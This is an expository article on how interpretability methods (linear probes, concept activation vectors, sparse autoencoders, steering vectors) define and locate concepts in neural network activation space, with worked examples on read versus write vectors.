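# Formal definitions of a concept in a neural network's representation space

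## Activations, directions and the methods to be compared

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs are good enough, but nobody decides in advance what the numbers in between should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. For instance, they ask whether something inside a language model stands for "written in French", and if so, where it is.

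Researchers have built many tools for finding concepts in a network's representation space, and the results often conflict. It is often unclear whether the results make conflicting claims about the network or only reflect different definitions of a concept. Comparing how well two methods find a concept therefore requires first deciding what the methods must have in common.

### Activation vectors and directions

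An activation vector, written **a**, is the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the ideas. If a layer has two units, and for some photograph the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 1, then **a** = (3, 1), an arrow in the plane. The layer's activation space, or representation space, is the space of all such arrows.

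A neuron is one coordinate of this vector. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define it more narrowly for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward block (or MLP block). This block is the part of a layer that transforms the vector at each position in the text separately. Such a neuron consists of one column of the block's first weight matrix and the nonlinear function that follows, and it counts as active when its value is positive. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

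A direction is a vector in the same space, considered without its length. The dot product measures how strongly an activation vector points along a direction **w**, and is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. With **w** = (1, 0), the dot product with (3, 1) is 3, the value of the first neuron. With **w** = (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, a value that neither neuron has by itself. A large positive result means that the direction is strongly present, zero means that the two vectors are at right angles, and a negative result means that they are more than 90 degrees apart.

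Reading a neuron is therefore a special case of reading a direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* that whether the neuron axes differ from other directions depends on the layer. They do inside a feed-forward block, because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream, the running sum to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, has no such function. One could multiply the vectors there by an invertible matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and have the same network with different coordinates.

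### Why researchers looked beyond single neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several human concepts that seem unrelated, so labelling each neuron with one concept is not enough. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active both for images of cats and for images of cars.

Neurons can be polysemantic for a harmless reason. If "cat" adds (1, 0) to the activation vector and "car" adds (0, 1), each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees turns "cat" into (0.71, 0.71) and "car" into (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both concepts. The two directions are still at right angles, and a dot product with either one recovers its concept exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use such a rotation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to show that polysemantic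 neurons can result from the choice of axes alone.

A more troublesome cause is superposition, in which a layer is hypothesised to store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks that had to compress five artificial input properties of unequal importance into two hidden numbers and then reconstruct them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

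Rarity matters because overlapping directions cause errors only when their concepts occur together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the vectors add up to (0, 0), which is also the vector for an input with no concept at all, so no method can tell the two apart. Spaces of many dimensions have far more room, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Whether large language models use this room is less certain than the toy results might suggest, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding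 AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis.

All of this presupposes that concepts are directions in the first place. The linear representation hypothesis states the assumption: for an input *x*,

**a**(*x*) ≈ *c*₁(*x*) **w**₁ + *c*₂(*x*) **w**₂ + …

where each **w** is the fixed direction of one concept and each *c* is the strength of that concept in the input. Only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, has to be linear. How the network works out that a photograph contains a dog can be as complicated as it likes. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add an argument from architecture: a neuron in the next layer computes a dot product before anything else, so it can pick up a linearly stored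 concept in a single step.

The strong version of the linear hypothesis says that every concept is a direction, and the weak version says that some are. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. Superposition needs only the weak version, because it assumes only that the concepts it describes are directions. The linear hypothesis does not require superposition, since a layer with few concepts could represent them all with directions at right angles to each other.

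### What goes into each method and what comes out

A linear probe starts with a human concept and inputs that people have labelled for it. The researcher runs the inputs through the network, records the activation vectors at one layer, and trains a small classifier on them, usually by logistic regression. This produces a weight vector **w**, a threshold, and an accuracy on fresh examples. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the concept that a linear classifier can read. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. For example, Shi and colleagues consider two independent, equally common concepts that share a single number, which one concept raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. The best linear predictor explains exactly half the variance of each concept, however rare they are, whereas a ReLU readout comes close to explaining all of it as they become rarer.

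Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018. The procedure is much the same, starting with a set of activations with the concept and a set without it, but the intended output is a direction. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes this direction as the normal vector of a linear separator, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets. Kim's group used it to measure how much a class score changes when the activation moves a little in that direction, for example how sensitive the "zebra" score is to "striped".

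The difference-of-means method averages the activation vectors for inputs with the concept, averages those for inputs without it, and subtracts the second average from the first, so it needs no classifier. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, treats this method as a baseline for finding concept directions. *ConEx* (2026), which calls its concept vectors CAVs, computes them the same way, on the grounds that a difference of means withstands perturbations better than a trained classifier does.

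So one name covers two procedures, and they can return quite different vectors. For example, two inputs without the concept might have activations (0, −3) and (0, 3), and two with it (1, −2) and (1, 4). The separator with the widest margin uses only the first coordinate, so its normal vector is (1, 0). The averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (1, 1), 45 degrees away. Dot products with (1, 1) are −3 and 3 for the inputs without the concept and −1 and 5 for those with it. No threshold separates them, so (1, 0) is better for detecting the concept. The vector (1, 1) still correctly describes how the average activation shifts when the concept appears, which makes it a better guess at what the concept's presence adds.

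Clustering needs no labels. The k-means algorithm takes a set of activation vectors and a number *k*, finds *k* centres and assigns each vector to its nearest centre. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review by Schwalbe (2022), describes ACE, an image method that clusters the activations of image patches, treats each cluster as a concept and uses its centre as the concept's vector. People then look at the patches in each cluster and decide what, if anything, they have in common.

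Matrix factorisation also works without labels. It approximates a matrix *A*, whose rows are the activation vectors, by a product of two matrices, *ZD*. The rows of *D* are directions, and each row of *Z* gives the coefficients that combine them to approximate one activation vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses orthogonal directions that capture as much variance as possible. It cannot return more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot be used to list concepts in superposition. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries in *Z* or *D*, so the contributions of different directions cannot cancel.

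The sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that ceiling. Researchers train it on a large collection of activation vectors from one place in the network. It has an encoder, which computes a long list of coefficients called the code **z**, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation vector from them:

**z** = ReLU(*W* **a** + **b**)  
**â** = *D* **z** + **c**

Each entry of the code is a latent. Its row in *W* determines when it is active, and its column in *D*, known as an atom, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. The vectors **b** and **c** are constant offsets. Training minimises, on average over the data,

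‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A count of active latents would be the more natural penalty, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it, and the total size is used instead. Atoms normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve its coefficients and double the length of its atoms, which would lower the penalty without making the SAE sparser.

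The three directions at 120 degrees can serve as both the rows of *W* and the columns of *D*, with no offsets. If the second concept is present with strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73), the code is (0, 2, 0), and the reconstruction is perfect, with three latents describing a two-dimensional space. The penalty, however, makes the code understate the concept slightly. For this input the loss is (2 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which with λ = 0.2 is smallest at *z* = 1.9. Later designs avoid this shrinkage, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest coefficients. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4 and another with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. The trainers chose these sizes, so they are not counts of the concepts in the model.

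In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training, so the method doesn't search for them. They label the inputs for the task and for each concept on a fixed list. The trained network has a layer in which each unit predicts one named concept, and it computes its final answer only from those predictions. A bird classifier might first predict wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. Accuracy suffers if the list omits something the task requires. According to Barez and colleagues, newer versions recover the accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, some of it unnamed.

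A steering vector is a vector **s** that a researcher adds to the activation vector while the network is running, replacing **a** with **a** + α**s**, where α sets the strength. It is often computed as a difference of means between two sets of prompts, and researchers look at how it changes the model's behaviour. For example, steering along a direction in the residual stream can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this success does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal. The direction that detects a concept may also differ from the one that produces it; *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats what activates a unit and what the unit does to the output as separate problems.

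### No common object

The methods thus return a classifier's weights, a cluster centre, a decoder atom, a unit with a name assigned in advance, and a vector to add. The claim that one method found a concept and another did not therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker defines "concept". Suppose that a probe for French text is 95 per cent accurate, but no latent of an SAE at the same layer is active only on French text. If a concept is whatever a linear readout can recover, another probe trained on the SAE's codes, as *SwordBench* does for its image concepts, might show that several latents together encode French. If a concept must be a single atom, the SAE has failed. If a concept is something the network uses, neither result settles the question until somebody alters the activations and observes the output.

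Researchers usually call what these methods look for a "feature", but the term does little to clarify what a concept is. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They preferred the last, though they admitted it was slightly circular, and advised against settling on a definition too early.

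Researchers still disagree about what "feature" means. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list the competing usages in *Position*, their argument for stating interpretability claims in causal terms. In work on network internals, "feature" may mean an individual neuron, a linear direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary, or a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). In the neighbouring field of causal representation learning, the corresponding objects are latent factors that generate the data and exist before any network does. Joshi and colleagues adopt a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is "simply a subspace" and further evidence is needed to show that it is interpretable. Barez and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect the behaviour that goes with it, which excludes most subspaces.

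"Concept" also has no fixed definition. Schwalbe defines it as "a notion that can be described using natural language", while Barez and colleagues allow concepts that "need not admit a natural human description". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to confusing the vehicle, a component inside the model, with the content, the property of the input it represents. This distinction is useful, but it does not determine which kind of component or property a definition should use. The requirement that a unit have a single meaning is also ambiguous. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests in current use, including a coherent set of activating inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another.

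Five definitions offer a common object on which methods could meet:

1. A concept is a virtual neuron, a function that assigns each input a number whether or not the network has a unit that computes it; *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) brings neurons, directions, SAE latents, CAVs and probes together in this way.
2. A concept is one element of a dictionary, a set of vectors whose weighted sums rebuild the activation vectors.
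3. A concept is the set of inputs to which it applies, the view that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) takes of human concepts.
4. A concept is a hidden cause, an unobserved variable with a probability distribution of its own, which some mixing process turns into the activations that researchers record, as in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026).
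5. A concept is a variable that interventions can change, so that altering the right part of an activation vector alters the output as a change in the concept itself would.

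## A concept as a virtual neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the broadest unit-based definition, in which a unit can be any function that maps the network's input to a single number. Examples include the value of a neuron, a weighted sum of neurons, the output of a linear probe, a named unit of a concept bottleneck model and an SAE latent. An attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, does not qualify because it outputs a vector. Because each unit outputs only one number, a concept that takes several numbers to describe would need several units.

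This broad definition is useful mainly because it makes very different methods comparable. Suppose the data are pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that is active only for pets produces the list 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The label "dog" gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the label "animal" gives six ones. Any score that compares a unit's list with a label's list works the same way whether the unit is a neuron, a probe or an SAE latent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* rewrites the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in this form and finds that many of the scores are unreliable.

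Another argument comes from the network's architecture. Every neuron in the next layer starts with a dot product, and training could have given its weights any direction, so a virtual neuron is a neuron that the next layer could have had. If only existing neurons counted, the contents of one layer would depend on what the next layer happens to do with them. In the residual stream, the coordinate axes are arbitrary, so it is hard to see why they should have priority over other directions.

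### The slots of a virtual neuron

Most of the units that researchers actually use have a simple form. They take a dot product with the activation vector, add a constant and apply a function φ to the result:

*z* = φ(**w** · **a** + *b*)

Here **w** is the read vector and *b* is the bias, which acts as a threshold. Some units also have a write vector **s** and add *z***s** to an activation vector. The methods differ in which of **w**, *b* and **s** they specify.

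| Method | Read vector **w** | Bias *b* | Activation function φ | Write vector **s** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron in a feed-forward block | incoming weights | incoming bias | ReLU or similar | outgoing weights |
| Linear probe | trained weights | trained threshold | sigmoid or yes/no cut-off | empty |
| CAV from a linear separator | normal vector of the boundary | intercept, unused in sensitivity tests | empty | empty, but users often put **w** here |
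| CAV from a difference of means | empty, but users often put **s** here | empty | empty | difference between the class averages |
| SAE latent | encoder row | encoder bias | ReLU, or a rule that keeps the *k* largest values | decoder atom |
| Steering vector | empty | empty | empty; the researcher sets the strength | the vector itself |

Only the feed-forward neuron and the SAE latent have an entry in every column. The neuron reads from the residual stream before its block and writes to it afterwards. The latent writes to a reconstruction of the activation vector, which the network does not use unless a researcher inserts it into the forward pass.

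A scalar function of the input covers the first three slots but not the fourth. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists steering vectors among its units, but a steering vector becomes a function of the input only when someone takes dot products with it, which is not its intended use. A probe and a steering vector for the same concept have no slot in common, so it makes little sense to ask which identifies the concept better without first converting one into the other.

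Matrix factorisations also differ in whether they supply a read vector. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, point out that non-negative matrix factorisation supplies directions for writing but no read vector, so finding the coefficients for a new input requires solving an optimisation problem. Principal component analysis uses the same vector for both purposes, which works because its directions are at right angles to each other. Doumanoglou and colleagues call the read vector a decoding direction and the write vector an encoding direction, which is the reverse of SAE terminology, where the read vectors are in the encoder and the write vectors are in the decoder.

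### Why reading and writing need different vectors

Suppose that a layer with two neurons represents how French a text is, *c*, and how formal it is, *u*, and that the two vary independently:

**a** = *c*(1, 0) + *u*(1, 1) = (*c* + *u*, *u*)

When we want to measure French, formality is a distractor, meaning variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept. The write vector for French is (1, 0), since that is what a unit of French adds. It is a poor read vector because its dot product with the activations is *c* + *u*, so a very formal English text could score higher than a casual French one. The read vector (1, −1) works because its dot product with the activations is (*c* + *u*) − *u* = *c*, the amount of French.

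Suppose a researcher steers with the read vector. A text with *c* = 1 and *u* = 3 has the activation vector (4, 3). Adding (1, −1) gives (5, 2), which is the activation vector of a text with *c* = 3 and *u* = 2. The researcher wanted to raise French by 1, but has raised it by 2 and lowered formality by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead gives (5, 3), which corresponds to *c* = 2 and *u* = 3, as intended.

In general, a read vector has to be at right angles to every distractor direction and have a dot product of 1 with the write vector, so it depends on what else the layer represents. If formality were stored along (0, 1) instead, the read vector for French would become (1, 0), while the write vector would still be (1, 0).

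With enough distractors, no exact read vector exists. If the layer also stored a third concept along (0, 1), as well as formality along (1, 1), the read vector for French would have to be at right angles to both. The only such vector in a plane is (0, 0). This is normal under superposition, so reading is approximate, and the bias and activation function become important for cutting off small false readings.

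### Converting one into the other

A read vector and some data are enough to work out the write vector, under one assumption. Write the activation vector as **a** = *c***s** + **n**, where **n** contains all the distractors, and assume that **n** is uncorrelated with *c*. The covariance of each neuron with *c* is then

Cov(**a**, *c*) = Var(*c*) **s** + Cov(**n**, *c*) = Var(*c*) **s**

Dividing by Var(*c*) gives **s**. If the read vector works, *c* equals **w** · **a**, and the covariance of **a** with **w** · **a** is Cov(**a**)**w**, where Cov(**a**) is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of neurons. So

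**s** = Cov(**a**)**w** / Var(**w** · **a**)

Stefan Haufe and colleagues published this conversion in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers had been misreading classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

In the French example, let *c* and *u* each have a variance of 1. The first neuron, *c* + *u*, has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The rows of Cov(**a**) are therefore (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of the reading, which is 1, gives the correct answer, **s** = (1, 0). Other variances for *c* and *u* give the same answer.

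The formula also explains why the two kinds of CAV disagreed in the earlier four-point example, where the separator gave (1, 0) and the difference of means gave (1, 1). The formula converts **w** = (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the two vectors have different roles in the same unit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the formula always converts the Fisher discriminant into the difference of means, apart from its length. The Fisher discriminant is a standard choice of read vector that maximises the separation between two classes relative to the spread within them.

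The formula cannot check whether the read vector **w** measures a meaningful concept. For any **w**, it returns the average change in the activations that accompanies a rise of 1 in the reading. For example, **w** = (1, 0) mixes French and formality, and the formula returns (1, 0.5). This is the correct average change for that reading, even though the mixture is meaningless.

### Going straight from labels to a write vector

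If people have labelled the inputs, a researcher can skip the read vector and predict the activations from the labels. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe. The more usual decoding probe predicts the labels from the activations, and the paper argues that the two answer complementary questions. Neuroscientists have long used both kinds of probe.

For a yes/no label *t* that is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, the encoding probe gives a familiar result. The slope of a regression of **a** on *t* is Cov(**a**, *t*) / Var(*t*). Let *p* be the share of inputs with the concept, and **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ the average activation vectors with and without it. Then

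Cov(**a**, *t*) = *p***μ**₁ − *p*(*p***μ**₁ + (1 − *p*)**μ**₀) = *p*(1 − *p*)(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀)

The variance of *t* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the slope is **μ**₁ − **μ**₀. Taking this difference of means is the simplest method for finding a direction, and it also gives a least-squares estimate of a write vector.

The difference of means still relies on the assumption that the distractors are unrelated to the concept. Suppose that *c* is 1 for French texts and 0 for the others, but many of the French texts are legal documents, so *u* is 0.5 higher on average in French texts. The difference of means is then (1, 0) + 0.5(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5), and adding this vector makes a text both more French and more formal. The covariance formula relies on the same assumption, so converting the correct read vector (1, −1) with it also gives (1.5, 0.5).

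If the texts also have formality labels, a regression on both labels recovers (1, 0) and (1, 1) exactly. Otherwise, one needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a text and its translation in the same register, which amounts to defining the direction through a counterfactual. In both cases, it is hard to know which distractors to control for. A difference of means accurately describes how the two sets of examples differ, but whether that difference is the concept depends on how people chose the examples.

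### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (*Navigating Neural Space*, 2025) investigated how much damage results from using a read vector where a write vector is needed. They compared filter-based CAVs, the weights of a linear classifier, with pattern-based CAVs, which come from regressing the activations on the labels. For binary labels, a pattern-based CAV is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

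Using the read vector instead of the write vector can give a wrong result in TCAV, the sensitivity test for which Been Kim and colleagues designed CAVs. In the French example, if a class score equals the second neuron's value, *u*, it depends on formality and not on French. A step along the write vector (1, 0) correctly leaves the score unchanged. A step along the read vector (1, −1) lowers it by 1, so a researcher who used that vector would wrongly conclude that French lowers the class score.

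Scaling can widen the angle between the read and write vectors. Suppose somebody multiplies the first neuron's output by 10 and divides the weights that follow it by 10, so that the network computes the same thing as before. The write vector for French becomes (10, 0), and the read vector becomes (0.1, −1) to undo the scaling. The angle between them grows from 45 degrees to 84. Pahde and colleagues prove that the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression always shrink in this way when a neuron's scale grows, and they present this as a defect of filter-based CAVs. The shrinking is correct for a read vector and is a problem only when somebody uses that vector to write.

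To measure the errors in real networks, Pahde and colleagues needed concepts with known true directions. They put timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and brightened 20 per cent of the images of one class in a set of children's hand X-rays. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of synthetic birds, they defined each of ten classes by a single part, such as a particular beak, and chose the other parts at random. They subtracted the activations of each image without the concept from those of the same image with it to get a true direction for that image.

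They fitted CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16. In every layer and on all three datasets, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true directions, and the filter-based CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The first result follows partly from the test's design, because the true direction is itself a shift in activations, which is what a difference of means estimates.

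Pahde and colleagues also used the CAVs for model correction, which is a harder test. They let networks learn the artefacts as shortcuts, then trained them further with a penalty on sensitivity to the CAV's direction. The differences were large for VGG16 with the timestamps. The uncorrected network was 28 per cent accurate on test images that all carried a timestamp. The best filter-based CAV raised this to 37 per cent and the pattern-based CAV to 69 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82 to 80 per cent.

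The advantage was much smaller in other tests. On the same task, the pattern-based CAV led the best filter-based one by 71 to 69 per cent in ResNet50 and by 73 to 72 per cent in a vision transformer. For sticking plasters already in the skin photographs, accuracy differed between methods by at most three points in all four networks. It seems that the choice of vector can matter a great deal, but that one cannot predict when.

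The results are similar for TCAV scores on FunnyBirds. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect on the class, and 0 and 1 mean the concept always lowers or always raises the class score. Since a single part defines each class, the scores for these parts should be as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum distance in VGG16, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet18, but filter-based CAVs reached it only in ResNet18.

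Pahde and colleagues still consider the filter-based CAV the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present, as in a concept bottleneck model.

### Learning both vectors without labels

Pattern-based CAVs still need a labelled set of examples for each concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues tried to learn complete pairs of read and write vectors from unlabelled images. Their method trains detectors of the form σ(**w** · **a** − *b*), where **a** is the activation vector of one image patch and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training favours solutions in which each patch activates only a few detectors. It also uses the rest of the network, on the assumption that when all the detectors are uncertain about an image, with outputs near 0.5, the network's prediction should be uncertain too.

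They compute the write vectors with the covariance formula, but apply it only to patches in which the detector finds the concept, because concepts can be correlated. A patch that shows a car is unlikely to show a tree, so across all patches the strengths of the two concepts vary in opposite directions and the formula mixes them up.

The French example shows why this can work. Let *c* be 0 for texts without French and range from 1 to 3 for texts with some, and let *u* be 0.5 higher whenever a text contains French. Over all texts, *u* and *c* rise together, which distorts the result. Among the texts with some French, *u* no longer depends on *c*, and the formula returns (1, 0). The remedy fails if formality keeps rising with the amount of French. It also requires a concept that comes in degrees, because an all-or-nothing concept has no variance left once the examples without it are removed.

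Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. It recovered the true write vectors almost perfectly. The concept strengths ranged from 0 to 5, and the typical error in them was 0.06. This error rose to 0.31 without the part of the training that keeps each read vector at right angles to the other concepts' write vectors.

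They then applied the method to the last convolutional layer of five image classifiers: ResNet18, ResNet50, EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and VGG16. For ResNet50 they used an enlarged version of Broden, and for the other four they used Broden itself, a collection of about 63,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. They used the labels only to evaluate the results.

The true write vectors of real networks are unknown, so they tested their write vectors indirectly. They took an image in which a detector found its concept, changed the pixels step by step to increase the detector's reading, and recorded how the activations moved. If the write vector is right, the activations should move along it. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90 per cent of the write vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the observed direction of movement (1 would be perfect agreement). Random vectors in spaces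 of this size would score close to 0. However, a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is the angle between the read and write vectors for French. The test therefore shows that the write vectors are roughly right, but it would not reliably catch the kind of error the method exists to prevent.

### Language models

In language models, the sharpest test so far is the one by Sadeghi and Becker. Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with a difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker instead constructed a continuous series of directions between the two:

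**w**(λ) ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₀)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for the distractors, as a good read vector should. As λ grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer, in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, using answers from the question set TruthfulQA for the first and 2,000 Yelp reviews for the second.

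Steering more strongly along a direction also causes larger side effects. To compare the directions fairly, they set the strength of each one so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

Detection worked best when λ was near the average variance per dimension. There, a random example with the concept had a higher reading than a random example without it in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a direction much closer to the difference of means. This gap between the best settings for detection and steering appeared in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations when the analysis was repeated at ten depths.

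How well the best detector steers compared with the difference of means depends on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and a direction between the two had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger effect than the difference of means. This gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen when the texts for fitting the directions matched those for steering, so the apparent departure from the theory came at least partly from the original mismatch in texts.

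Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another using linear maps between the two activation spaces, and read and write vectors need different maps. A write vector is a displacement, so the map from model A to model B applies to it directly. A read vector from A works in B only if B's activations are first mapped back to A, which is equivalent to multiplying the read vector by the transpose of the map from B to A. Transferred read vectors kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's detection performance above chance. Transferred differences of means kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect, and did worse than the read vectors in 11 of 12 cases. But nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance, and they note that errors in the maps may explain part of the loss.

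Other work suggests that one ability can exist without the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a language model carry out a task when added to its activations. Some steered the model with more than 90 per cent accuracy even though its output layer did not translate them into any coherent set of words. The paper therefore splits the linear representation hypothesis into two independent claims, one about decoding and one about steering. It also cites a finding that SAE latents that respond to a concept in the input rarely promote it in the output. The two vectors of an SAE latent need not belong to the same human concept.

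### Splitting one neuron into several

Virtual neurons can also be derived from real ones. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) looked for a separate direction for each meaning of polysemantic neurons in the image classifier Inception V3. They collected the 100 images that activated a neuron most, grouped them by the distance between their activation vectors over the whole layer, and averaged the vectors in each group. For example, neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and the method gave one direction for each. A third group, of net-like patterns, was too small to keep.

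In a small study, eight people correctly identified the odd image out every time among images from these directions. The number of concepts, however, depended on the distance threshold. Neuron 1, which responded to underwater scenes, split into general underwater scenes and scuba divers at a low threshold but remained a single concept at a higher one. O'Mahony and colleagues regard this setting as a useful control for the user, but it also means that the method cannot determine how many concepts a neuron has.

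In 2024, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, in *PURE*, used the term "virtual neuron" for something else. They assumed that a polysemantic neuron has several meanings because several circuits lead into it, such as one that detects hairy dogs and another that detects mazes. For each of a neuron's 100 most activating images, they calculated how much every neuron *i* in the layer below contributed to its activation:

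contribution of *i* = (activation of *i*) × (rate at which the neuron's activation changes with *i*)

They then grouped the images by these contributions, usually into two clusters. Each cluster is a virtual neuron, and a new image belongs to the one whose centre is nearest.

They tried this on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet classifiers and judged the groups with CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. Grouping by contributions separated the meanings better than grouping by activations, the approach of O'Mahony and colleagues. For example, one neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations also reflected whether the picture contained an aeroplane or a boat, which was irrelevant to that neuron, but the contributions did not. They assumed, without testing it, that images CLIP places close together also look alike to people.

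A PURE unit is a scalar function of the input, so it satisfies the broad definition, but it does not fit the slots. Its value is the original neuron's activation when the right circuit is active and zero otherwise, and no single read vector in the neuron's own layer computes that. The next layer receives one number from the neuron, whichever circuit produced it, so it needs information from other neurons to distinguish dogs from mazes. PURE therefore describes how an activation was produced, whereas a read vector describes what one can recover from the layer afterwards, so two claims to have split a neuron into virtual neurons may not be comparable.

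### What a virtual neuron needs besides a direction

The main objection to the definition is that every direction in activation space defines a virtual neuron and so counts as a concept. In the French example, the read vector (3, −7) gives 3*c* − 4*u*, a scalar function that corresponds to no recognisable concept. Even a layer with two neurons has infinitely many virtual neurons. If all of them are concepts, no claim to have found one can be false.

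Labels alone do not solve the problem. A linear classifier in *d* dimensions can separate *d* + 1 or fewer points however they are labelled, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. With 200 images and a layer of 2,048 neurons, even random labels will normally produce a CAV that separates the examples perfectly. Researchers who work with virtual neurons therefore add a further criterion, usually without including it in the definition.

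The criterion for a probe is accuracy on held-out examples. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* requires a description in words that predicts whether the unit is active. This second criterion excludes 3*c* − 4*u* unless someone can find such a description for it, but it makes being a concept depend on what people can put into words.

To test a CAV statistically, users of TCAV repeat the sensitivity measurement with random vectors and keep the CAV only if its scores differ significantly from those of the random vectors. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut et al., 2024) shows why passing this test doesn't establish what the CAV represents. It calls a CAV entangled with a second concept if the CAV also gives higher readings for inputs with that concept than for inputs without it. For example, a CAV trained on striped objects may also respond to red ones, so a significant result may be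 due to the colour. By this definition, the vector (1, 0) is entangled with formality when used as a read vector for French. Nicolson and colleagues also found that the choice of examples without the concept can substantially change a CAV's meaning, and they recommend checking CAVs for related concepts against each other.

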